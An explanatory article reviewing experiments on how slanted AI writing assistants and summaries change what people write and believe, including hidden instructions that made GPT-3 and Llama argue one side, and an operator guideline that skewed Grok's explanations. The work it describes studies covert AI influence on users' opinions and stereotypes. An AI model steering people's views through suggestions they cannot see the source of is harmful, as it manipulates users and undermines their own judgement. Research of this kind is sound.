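# How bias in AI writing tools passes into users' own thinking

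## How does AI text get mixed into a person's own writing?

AI writing tools are programs that complete, draft or rewrite text inside a person's document. Most now run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next words. The tool's words are mixed with the person's own, so if they lean towards certain opinions or topics, that bias can end up in text that carries the person's name. Researchers have been testing since at least 2018 how much this bias affects what people write, and whether it also changes what they believe.

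A person writing a short essay on the death penalty types half a sentence and stops to think. A second or two later, an AI tool suggests an ending in grey after the cursor. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* gives an example from one experiment, in which the suggested text said the death penalty "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment". The writer may have been about to discuss cost, or may not have decided what to say. The ending is grammatical and relevant, so she presses Tab to accept it, and her essay now contains a constitutional argument. It has become a blended text, which combines a person's words with an AI's without marking which are which.

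### Forms of blending

An inline suggestion is AI text that appears at the cursor while a person writes. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, call this the most common way for AI suggestions to enter writing. Gmail's version, Smart Compose, is on by default, but users can switch it off, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. Android Authority explains that suggestions appear in light grey and turn black when the user accepts them, and that a user who doesn't want one can keep typing. Each decision is small and quick, and a user who changes their mind later has to delete the words like any others. Much of the mixing happens within single sentences. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built an assistant that offered text after a pause of three-quarters of a second. About 25% of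 the sentences in the resulting posts were joint work, typically with the person writing the opening words and the model writing the rest, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model.

With a rewriting tool, the person writes first and the model revises. Gmail offers buttons such as Polish, Formalize, Elaborate and Shorten for an email the user has already written (9to5Google, *Gmail making Help Me Write, AI summaries, & Suggested Replies free*, 2026). Since July 2026, users can also type the change they want, and undo or redo it (Google, *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail*, 2026). The user then judges the finished text as a whole and can easily miss a change in the strength of a claim. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine a person who drafts the sentence "AI might be a useful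 tool for personalizing the education of students" and clicks "Improve my post". The tool returns a text that urges readers to "embrace the potential of AI", keeping the topic and the position but dropping the "might". LinkedIn had a similar button for more than two years. In July 2026, the company replaced it with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, 2026).

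A drafting tool can write a complete text from as little as a one-line prompt or a few notes. The user can edit the text, discard it or ask for another, but there is a lot to check, and people check lightly. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. One of three leading models then wrote an alternative paragraph from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. The researchers told the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, most of them slightly, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. Saving effort is unlikely to explain that preference, since they had already written their own paragraphs.

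A person can paste text from a chatbot without any special tool. They ask in one window, read the answer, and copy some or all of it into a document in another. The open chat shows both the request and the answer, but only the copied text goes into the document.

### How common blending is

Surveys of the general public suggest that most people still don't regularly use AI to write. In April 2026, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 16% of American adults used AI to help them write at least weekly, while 54% never did. Among those who did, 45% had used it to reword particular sentences, 38% had it write parts of a text, and 14% had sent whole AI-written texts without editing them. These figures may undercount inline suggestions, because someone who presses Tab to accept one in an email may not think of that as using AI.

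Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* (2026), and in January 2026 the company began offering its drafting tool to all of them for free, starting with English in the United States. According to an internal Google figure reported by Fortune (2026), 70% of business customers who used the tool took its suggestion. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists writing among the leading uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing dominated work-related use. Harvard's summary of the research puts writing at 40% of work messages in June 2025, and about two-thirds of those writing messages were requests to edit, critique or summarise existing text.

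Blending AI text with one's own is already the norm in some professions. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated its extent from words that language models overuse, such as "these". Based on the 2018–2022 trend, they expected the word in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but found it in 50%. The extra 17 points came from the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, which implies AI help in at least a quarter of all abstracts (0.17/0.67). With larger sets of words, the estimate for full papers reached 89%. That estimate includes any detectable help, even light editing, and assumes that scientists' own vocabulary has not drifted much towards the models'. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were about twice as common in Discussion sections (68%), where scientists interpret their results, as in Methods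 sections (32%).

### Where a slant comes from

A slant is a model's tendency to produce one view, framing or choice of topics more often than others, whether or not anyone intended it. It can begin in the training data, because a model tends to produce continuations that were frequent in the text it learned from, and that text is never an even sample of opinion. Balancing the data may not remove the slant. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) built a simple phrase predictor for restaurant reviews. Because online reviews are mostly favourable, they trained it on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. Its suggestions still leaned positive at the start of sentences, where raters judged the suggested phrase more positive than the reviewer's actual words in 164 of 263 cases. Arnold and colleagues suspected that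 even one-star reviews contain friendly phrases, such as a mention that a friend had recommended the place.

Developers then tune the model. People score sample answers, the developer trains a second model (a reward model) to imitate the scores, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters like confident, cheerful prose, the tuned model will write more of it, even for users who are neither confident nor cheerful. Röttger and colleagues used reward models to keep AI paragraphs closer to the writers' own political stance, which reduced the distortion but also lowered users' acceptance of the text. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) points out that people outside the companies see little of these tuning choices. It also describes a hypothetical case in which a provider makes its assistant more soothing and hopeful, which mutes anger about policing more than anger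 about taxes.

The last layer is the operator's instructions. A company that builds a product on a model can add text to every request, and the user never sees it. Jakesch and colleagues made their assistant take sides by adding an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. An instruction can also create a slant without being meant to. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X in which the model Grok explains posts to readers. On abortion, the context Grok supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions.

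### From the model to the writer's beliefs

A model's bias has to pass through several steps to change what someone thinks. The model must be biased, and the particular suggestion must share that bias. The writer must keep the suggestion, so that the text expresses the view. The writer must then come to hold the view, and it must affect judgements they later make without the tool. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones occur, so evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

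The opinions that models state when asked only partly predict how they will slant a person's writing. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared these opinions with the direction in which the same models pushed other people's posts, and found a moderate correlation (r = 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match). The models spoke favourably of atheism, for example, but edited posts against it. In the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the slant also depended on context. When the assistant wrote a whole sentence, 86% of its suggestions supported the side the researchers had chosen, but only 62% did when it had to finish a sentence that the person had begun.

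About one in four participants in that experiment accepted none of the AI's text. Writers who do accept a sentence may be in a hurry, or may find it good enough for the purpose. A slanted text therefore shows what a person was willing to submit. Researchers need to measure the person's attitude, the view they report holding, separately, usually with a survey after the task. A survey answer given minutes after writing doesn't show what the same person would say a month later, or about a related question.

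Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem more confident to readers, by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale. They call such a gap a distortion. It describes readers' impressions, and writers can sound more confident without becoming so.

### How experiments measure a shift

Most of the opinion experiments use a slanted assistant, which researchers have deliberately set to favour one side, and compare its users with a control group that writes without it. Suppose 50 of 100 assisted writers support a policy afterwards. That figure is hard to interpret without the control group, in which 40 of 100 support it. If the assistant was assigned at random, the 10-point gap is the estimate of its effect.

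With a baseline survey, researchers can compare each participant's answers before and after writing. Someone who goes from 3 to 4 has moved by one point. But people who have just stated a view may feel bound to stick to it, so Jakesch and colleagues left the baseline out and asked participants at the end what they had believed at the start. Those recollections differed depending on which assistant participants had used, so they are a poor substitute for a baseline.

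People often answer on a five-point scale where, for instance, 1 means disagreement, 3 means "not sure" and 5 means full agreement. The average doesn't show how many people changed their answers or by how much. A rise from 3.0 to 3.4 can mean that 40 people in 100 moved up one point, or that 10 moved from 1 to 5.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers use the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In the social media experiment, judges rated sentences from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (good). The posts of assisted writers differed from those of the control group by about 0.29 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so d = 0.29/0.58 = 0.5. Jakesch and colleagues call that large, but by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.2 is small. If scores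 follow a bell curve, the average member of the shifted group is beyond about 69% of the control group when d is 0.5, and beyond about 58% when d is 0.2.

The common measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the odds ratio, the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. It is easy to misread as a ratio of shares. Röttger and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.1 for readers taking an AI-assisted writer to be a native English speaker. If half the readers would have thought so anyway (odds of 1 to 1), the new odds are 4.1 to 1, or about 80 readers in 100. The share of readers is then only 1.6 times as large, although the odds are 4.1 times as high.

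### From tone to opinion

The 2018 restaurant study was an early test of several links. Arnold and colleagues asked 38 people to name four restaurants they knew, two better than average and two worse, and rate each out of five stars. The participants then reviewed all four on their phones, using a keyboard that suggested whole phrases. The system generated 400 candidate phrases for each set of suggestions. Among those that fitted the sentence, it favoured the phrases most typical of five-star reviews in one condition and of one-star reviews in the other. The instructions called the phrases "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't take them as advice on what to write.

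The tone of the phrases carried over into the reviews. On a scale from 0 to 2, reviews written with the positive phrases averaged 1.22 for positive content, compared with 0.98 for those written with the negative phrases. This gap is about three-quarters as large as the gap associated with one extra star. Negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" phrases were mildly positive on average. Participants also left more favourable comments about the positively skewed keyboard.

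The phrases changed what people wrote, but the study did not show that they changed people's opinions of the restaurants. After writing, people raised their star ratings by an average of 0.27 with positive phrases and 0.1 with negative ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 38 participants, the study could easily have missed a small shift.

A diner can draw on the memory of a meal, but someone giving an opinion on a public question may still be forming it while typing. Later research moved from tone to such opinions. Jakesch and colleagues studied opinions about the social effects of social media. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* followed with two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote with biased suggestions and then reported their own attitudes.

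## Does writing with a slanted assistant change what people believe?

Three experiments, with just over 4,000 participants in total, have tested this question directly. In each one, people who wrote with an assistant set to favour one side were closer to that side in a survey afterwards than people who wrote alone. The shifts were modest, and the researchers measured them soon after the writing. Largely the same team ran all three experiments, since four of the five people who wrote the 2023 social media study also co-wrote the 2026 paper that reports the other two.

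### How the researchers gave the assistant a side

Jakesch and colleagues took their question, "Is social media good for society?", from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on controversial issues. They wanted a subject that most people could write about and that few were too set in their views to discuss. Participants saw a mock-up of a Reddit discussion page and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups: 507 people wrote unaided, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that opposed it.

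The assistant ran on GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Each time a participant paused, the software sent the model the question, the hidden instruction to take a side, and the unfinished post. In early trials, when someone had argued strongly for the other side, the model continued that argument despite the instruction. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

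A participant with the favourable assistant might type "Social media makes teenagers anxious. It also" and stop. The model then receives, in order, the hidden question and instruction, the sentence about teenagers, an order to continue the essay with a sentence on why social media is good, and the words "It also". An obvious completion is "helps them stay close to friends who live far away". The software removes the instructions, so the participant sees only a fluent ending to their own sentence.

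Suggestions appeared letter by letter, at an uneven pace, as if a second person were typing. The software kept requesting text from the model until at least two sentences had appeared. Participants could accept the text a word at a time or request a different suggestion. Someone who stopped to think could therefore read two sentences of argument for one side before typing another word.

### What participants wrote

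To find out what the posts argued, Jakesch and colleagues split them into 9,223 sentences and recruited 500 other people to judge whether each sentence argued that social media is good for society, bad for society, both or neither. For example, "Social media also helps to create a sense of community" counted as good. When more than one judge rated a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

People who wrote alone were mildly critical of social media, with 38% of their sentences arguing that it is bad and 28% that it is good. People whose assistant favoured social media were 2.04 times as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well). People whose assistant was critical of social media were 2.0 times as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

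The favourable assistant probably raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%. That is an increase of a little more than half, which is large for a tool that participants were free to ignore. Reading the reported effect of 2.04 as a doubling of the share would give about 57%, but the researchers used logistic regression, which normally produces odds ratios, and an odds ratio of 2.04 raises 28% to only about 44%. The average scores also support the lower figure. On the scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), unaided writing averaged about −0.10 (0.28 minus 0.38), and the favourable assistant raised this by about 0.29, to 0.19. If 57% of the assisted sentences had been favourable, 38% would have to have been critical, the same share as without an assistant. If 44% were favourable, the critical share falls to 25%, which is more plausible.

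The slant was present from the first sentence. Unaided writers tended to open with two favourable statements, follow with two critical ones and end critically. People with the critical assistant also began more positively than they ended, but they were more negative than unaided writers at every stage. People with the favourable assistant were more positive throughout. Most participants seem to have composed the post much as they would have anyway, but with a different balance of favourable and critical points.

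These results don't show that participants meant what they wrote. They earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and pressing Tab to accept suggestions is a quick way to reach five sentences. Jakesch and colleagues checked the logs for signs that participants had accepted text for convenience. Wholesale copying was uncommon, with only one in ten letting the model write more than three-quarters of the post. People whose own views probably matched the assistant's also accepted more of its suggestions than people who disagreed with it, so at least some participants were choosing suggestions by their content.

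The assistant shifted the opinions in posts more when people wrote quickly. Among those who finished in less than 160 seconds, it moved the average opinion by 0.38 on the −1 to 1 scale (0.31 to 0.45). Among those who took four to six minutes, it moved the average by 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27), or d = 0.34. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that convenience contributed to the slant but could not account for all of it, since five minutes is ample time to write five sentences.

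The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison between fast and slow writers is weaker evidence than it appears. Accepting suggestions saves time, so some people may have been fast because they accepted a lot of the model's text. People were also not randomly assigned to write quickly or slowly, so the two groups differ in other ways. Slow writers may not agree with every sentence they keep, either. The survey is a better test of whether people's views changed, because they answered it without the assistant's help.

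### What participants said they believed

After the writing task, participants answered the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Jakesch and colleagues had chosen their sample size for this question, based on the shifts they had seen in pilot studies. In the control group, 35% said yes, 33% said no, and the rest were undecided. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes, a difference of d = 0.22 from the control group. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by nearly as much (d = 0.19).

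These effects are small, less than half the size of the effect on the posts (d = 0.5). The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but most of the slant in the writing evidently did not carry over into the survey. Still, ten people in a hundred is a sizeable difference after one short post.

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. It can occur without a message or anyone trying to persuade, because the model makes some views easier to express than others. The idea extends research on defaults, which found that people's choices depend on which option takes the least effort. Anyone who looks at a form can see the default, but a model's leanings are harder to see because they can vary with the user, the product and the half-finished sentence, and even its developers may not know about them. The experiment tested only part of this idea, since the researchers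 slanted the model on purpose.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the gap between 45% and 35% is a fair estimate of the assistant's overall effect, even without a baseline survey. But without that survey, it is impossible to tell whose views changed. Undecided people may have taken a side, or opponents may have changed their minds. Participants' recollections of their earlier views cannot settle this, because the assistants had shifted those recollections by 14% of a standard deviation.

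Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the key question straight after the writing task, and they later asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most mentioned opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants, and about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. If that 14% began with the same views as everyone else, about a third of them would have answered "good" anyway. Even if all the others had switched to please the researchers, the gap would have been about 9 points, but it was 10. Guessing could have inflated the result, but it is unlikely to have produced it unless many more people guessed than admitted it.

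A harder objection is that people may just be avoiding contradicting themselves. Someone who has just written five sentences praising social media might tick "good" to look consistent, then give a different answer the next day. The experiment cannot rule this out, and placing a few other questions between the writing and the opinion question only partly helps. Consistency and belief are also hard to separate, since several psychological theories hold that people come to believe things because they have written or done something that fits them.

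### Adding a baseline

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, led the two later experiments with Jakesch and others. Their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans in advance.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment that repeated the basic design on a new topic, standardized testing in education. Of the 1,485 participants, some wrote about the topic alone, and others used a GPT-3.5 assistant that the researchers had set to favour such tests and that suggested phrases of about 24 words. The survey afterwards included questions on unrelated subjects to make its purpose harder to guess. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant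 were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone.

That 0.45-point shift is probably larger, in standard deviations, than the one Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023. Answers on a 1-to-5 scale have a standard deviation of at most about 2, when half the people answer 1 and half answer 5. Even then, d would be 0.22. If the standard deviation were 1.2, d would be nearly 0.4.

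The other experiment supplied the missing baseline by surveying 1,097 people some weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant ran on GPT-4. After that long, few people would remember exactly which number they had chosen on the survey, or feel bound to repeat it. Dolan reports that people who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier answers towards its side, while the control group did not. Without a control group, the shift could have been due to news events or the effort of writing an essay.

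This largely answers the objection about the baseline. It also extends the finding to subjects such as the death penalty, on which many people have long-standing views, whereas Jakesch and colleagues had picked a topic on which few people do. The assistant leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others, so the result does not depend on one political direction. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an average shift of almost half a point across the two experiments. That average can hide large differences between topics. Views on fracking, which many people have seldom thought about, could have moved much further than views on the death penalty.

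A baseline does less to answer the objection that participants may have wanted to be consistent with their essays. It shows that people's answers changed, but they still gave the second answer soon after writing. A participant who wanted to match what they had just written would also have moved away from their first answer.

### Is it the arguments or the writing?

Perhaps participants changed their minds only because the assistant's suggestions contained information that was new to them. A participant who reads that standardized tests let colleges compare students from very different schools may find the point convincing wherever it appears. In that case, a writing assistant would influence beliefs much as a one-sided leaflet does.

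Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the information in the AI's suggestions explains their influence. In the experiment on standardized testing, a third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. If information were the whole explanation, the list should have shifted people's views about as much as the assistant did, but the assistant had the stronger effect. The information may well explain some of the influence, but an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that it does not fully explain it.

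The list is also relevant to the worry that participants adjusted their answers to please the researchers. A page of one-sided arguments is a much clearer hint about a study's purpose than a few grey words at the cursor, so participants who read the list had at least as much reason to adjust their answers.

The comparison does not isolate the act of writing. People saw the list before they wrote the essay, while the suggestions appeared throughout, each fitted to the sentence in progress. People using the assistant may have seen the arguments more often, or read them more closely because they had to decide whether to accept them. A stricter test would show people the same suggestions at the same moments, but in a side panel with no way to insert them. If attitudes still moved as much, inserting the suggestions would matter less than when they appeared.

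Reading slanted AI text can influence people's attitudes even when they aren't writing with it. Spiro (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested slanted AI summaries on pages of search results, across four publicly debated topics. People who saw a summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, policy support and intentions, compared with people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no difference to policy support or intentions. The evidence from the list suggests that co-writing adds to the effect of reading.

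Another finding seems at first to suggest that the shift in views doesn't depend on writing. In the testing experiment, about 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that the shift occurred even among them. Science News also counts people who accepted nothing among those whose views shifted. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough even if people resist using them".

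This claim needs more caution than the main result. The average shift remains when the researchers include the people who accepted nothing, and that finding is solid because it compares everyone randomly assigned the assistant with everyone who was not. The more striking claim, that the people who accepted nothing shifted their views as a group, is less certain. They chose to accept nothing, and nobody can identify the people in the control group who would have done the same, so the two groups being compared may have differed from the start. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that happened here too, opponents of testing would have been overrepresented among the 30% who accepted nothing, which would have hidden a shift rather than created the appearance of one. But that 30% could also have included more people who write easily without help.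 They may already have thought better of tests because they did well in them at school, which could make it look as if the assistant had shifted their views.

People can also take up a suggestion without accepting it. Someone might read a suggestion that tests give poor students a chance to stand out, decline it, and make the same point two sentences later in different words, and the log would record no acceptance. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions on the social media question and found that topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after allowing for text the writers accepted directly. The result for people who never pressed Tab therefore does not show that attitudes can shift while the writing stays the same, because their essays may still have been slanted.

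### Tests by other teams

Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reported that the original team had already repeated the experiment on another topic with the same outcome. That may have been the experiment on standardized testing, so counting it as a fourth risks counting the same experiment twice.

The closest test of attitudes by a separate research group gave mixed results. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write stories about their own lives under some future policy. Participants fill in a form about their circumstances. The system writes an opening based on it and works out how events might unfold, and participants continue the story. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a continuation, which they can accept with Tab.

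One of two preregistered experiments had 1,007 American adult participants. Some spent about six minutes using an AI system to write a story in which they waited 14 months for an appointment because of cuts to grants that train medical specialists. A comparison group used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The story about cuts raised support for science funding by only 0.10 standard deviations relative to that group, and the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.24) included zero. In the other experiment, 894 people took part, and the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's daily life. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.67 standard deviations (0.52 to 0.82), a much larger effect than the one in the social media study.

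It is unclear why people's views moved on one topic and barely moved on the other. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected more movement on satellites because the subject divides people less. The topic may still have limited the effect, since most Americans say they support science, which leaves less room for an increase. But the researchers also changed the survey from two questions to seven sliders running from 0 to 100, partly so that fewer people would start near the top of the scale. Either the topic or the new measure could be responsible.

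An assistant may have the most influence over people who are still working out what they think. Among people who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, the story raised support by 0.21 standard deviations compared with irrelevant writing. Among everyone else, the effect was close to zero. In the satellite experiment, the effect was also larger among people who knew little about the issue, though those who knew more shifted their views too.

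Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed the part of the system that writes suggestions not to attribute thoughts or emotions to the participant, which sets it apart from a slanted autocomplete. It mostly supplied concrete detail, such as what happens when navigation fails on the way to work, and the participants added the feelings. Attitudes on satellites thus moved a long way without the tool having to supply opinions. But everyone who wrote about satellites wrote about an attack that did harm, and no group wrote a story that pointed the other way, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI's slant from that of imagining a disaster with any kind of help.

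Both experiments had a third group that read a fixed story by an expert on the same broad subject, partly to check whether people were just giving the answers the researchers wanted. On satellites, co-writing shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading did and 0.67 more than irrelevant writing did, which implies that the expert's story alone moved attitudes by only about 0.13. The pattern resembles the one with the list of arguments, but the evidence is weaker because the fixed and personal stories differed in content as well as form.

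Other researchers have tested only whether a model's bias reaches the text. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. Each student received one of several short biographies, which came in male and female versions that differed only in name and pronouns. One group wrote alone, another could consult a chatbot with neutral instructions, and a third could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to recommend stereotypically male or female careers. Both chatbots used Llama 3.3, a more recent model than those in the three opinion experiments.

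The researchers used a classifier to count sentences that described the graduate as independent, ambitious or successful. When the biased model wrote essays by itself, the share of such sentences was 34 percentage points higher for men than for women. In essays by students who had consulted it, the gap was 24 points, so about 70% of the model's bias reappeared in text the students wrote themselves. The gap was 12 points among students who wrote alone and 3 points among those who used the neutral chatbot. Nearly all of the change came from weaker descriptions of women. Hossain and colleagues measured essays rather than beliefs, so a student may have written that a young woman would make a good nurse without thinking any differently about women's careers.

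Hossain and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Wambsganss and colleagues looked for gender bias in German peer reviews that students had written with AI suggestions. They found no significant bias in either the students' text or the suggestions. Because the tool showed no significant bias to pass on, the study is only weak evidence against transfer. It does suggest that AI assistance doesn't distort writing in every respect researchers might measure.

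### How far the results apply outside the experiments

Jakesch and colleagues made their assistant strongly one-sided to find out how much influence such a tool could have. They expect most real products to express less definite views. Their early trials suggest one reason. Without the second hidden instruction, the model tended to go along with anyone who had already argued firmly for a position. Real products without such instructions may often do the same, so the experiments probably exaggerate how far these products pull people with clear views towards the other side.

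Bhat and colleagues defend using a strong slant as an extreme case that makes the process easier to see. Writers have to read a suggestion, judge it and fit it into their text whether its bias is blatant or faint. This is a good reason to trust the experiments about how the influence works, but not to expect the same amount of influence from a weaker slant.

Jakesch and colleagues also argue that their study could underestimate the effect of everyday tools. Their participants used the assistant once, whereas people use the assistants built into their email and document software for years. Small effects in the same direction might add up, but they might also fade as users get used to the tool, or cancel out if the slant varies between subjects. Williams-Ceci's experiments did not test repeated use either.

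The three opinion experiments are also limited by the age of their models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have long since been overtaken by newer systems. It is hard to predict whether newer models would shift opinions more or less. A model that follows instructions more reliably would keep to its assigned side with less prompting and might argue for it better, but one trained to be even-handed might drift back towards a balanced position. The Llama 3.3 results show that a hidden instruction could still slant people's text with a later model, but not whether their attitudes would change too.

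Jakesch and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific, a website where people complete studies for pay. Six in ten leaned liberal, and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't make the sample representative of the public. In their study on science funding, Ashkinaze and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, but matched their sample to quotas for age, sex and political party. Hossain's students worked in a supervised room without access to other AI tools, so the effect on text, at least, is not limited to people doing paid tasks at home.

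The situation may matter more than the sample. Participants in the social media study were replying to a mock discussion page, so they weren't writing in front of friends or trying to win an argument. Someone writing to a local newspaper under their own name would presumably take more care over each sentence. But people also spend no more than six minutes on many real online comments.

The largest gap in the evidence is that neither the 2023 study nor the two experiments that followed it measured attitudes weeks or months after the writing. Dolan notes that the shift may or may not last that long. In the experiment with four topics, the long interval came before the essay, so it can't show how quickly the effect fades. A follow-up would also have to take place before the researchers explained the bias to participants, as Jakesch and colleagues later did in a private message that linked to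 arguments on both sides. In their ethics discussion, they judged that the shift they had caused was probably temporary, and no greater than the shifts advertising ordinarily causes.

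## Do people keep an AI's bias when they judge alone?

The death penalty has no agreed right answer, so people in the writing experiments who moved towards the assistant's side had not necessarily made a mistake. They also used the assistant for only one short essay. Psychologists have studied the same kind of influence with simpler judgements, such as whether a group of faces looks sad. In most of these tasks, the researchers know the correct answer, can repeat the exercise hundreds of times, and can remove the AI to see how people judge without it.

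### Following advice on the screen

People often follow a biased AI's advice while they can see it. In a hiring task described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose candidates alone, but followed a severely biased AI's picks about 90% of the time. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) write in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people can be swayed even when they think the recommendations are poor.

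Advice can also push people against their own stereotypes. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of young white men and women and chose the character traits that best fitted their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored how strongly they associated each trait with men or women. Participants first judged 24 faces alone, and tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female ones for women. They then judged 24 new faces with recommendations they believed came from an AI.

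In two of the experiments, the recommendations were two highlighted words in a list of six. The gap between the traits people chose for men and for women widened when these words matched the stereotypes. It reversed when they contradicted the stereotypes, with participants giving women more typically male traits than they gave men. The other two experiments used GPT-3.5 to turn three traits into a description of about 30 words, and the gap again widened or reversed depending on whether the description matched or contradicted the stereotypes. Descriptions based on neutral traits removed the gap in the experiment where the researchers had told the model to repeat the traits word for word, but not in the one where it could paraphrase.

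Stereotypical advice seemed to influence people more than advice that contradicted stereotypes. In a highlighting experiment with 191 people, Allan and colleagues found that the gap in participants' choices was 46% as large as the gap in the recommendations when the advice was stereotypical, and 29% as large when it was counter-stereotypical. Part of that difference arises because the measure doesn't subtract the stereotyping participants showed at the start. But participants were also more reluctant to give men typically female traits, while they took both kinds of advice equally often for women's faces. Counter-stereotypical advice worked better as a written description than as highlighted words.

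The reversal shows that a biased AI can do more than bring out what people already think, but not that anyone's view of men and women changed. The recommendations stayed on the screen until participants confirmed their choices, and nobody judged more faces alone afterwards. Participants also had little reason to reject a highlighted word, because it's hard to judge a stranger's character from a photograph.

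### Drift in people's own answers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured people's own judgement more directly by asking for an answer before each piece of advice. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled new sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

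The program enlarged the bias because only 63% of the answers it learned from were correct. In an extreme case, Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". The faces were useless for predicting these answers, so the best strategy was to answer "more sad" every time, which would match 53% of them, and the program did this. When they trained it on correct answers with only 3% switched, the bias stayed at 3 points.

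Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the program as a partner. For each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the program disagreed and almost never when it agreed. In a separate check, people without a partner changed about 4% of their answers.

Their first answers changed too, even though they gave them before seeing the program's answer for the same faces. Working alone, they had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program as a partner, they said it 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last. They could not have been copying the program's answer to each set, so they must have picked up its general tendency.

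People who received other people's answers switched much less often, and their first answers did not drift significantly. This comparison alone can't show whether people defer more to machines, because the human answers (about 55% "more sad") were also less biased than the program's. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more versions in which they misled participants about where the answers came from.

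| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched after a disagreement | "More sad" first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Participants were nearly three times as likely to switch to the human answers when they thought an AI had produced them. The drift in their first answers depended on both the label and how biased the answers were. Participants had heard that the AI was trained for the task, so someone unsure after a half-second glimpse of 12 faces could sensibly use its answers as feedback. Glickman and Sharot describe this kind of learning as potentially rational.

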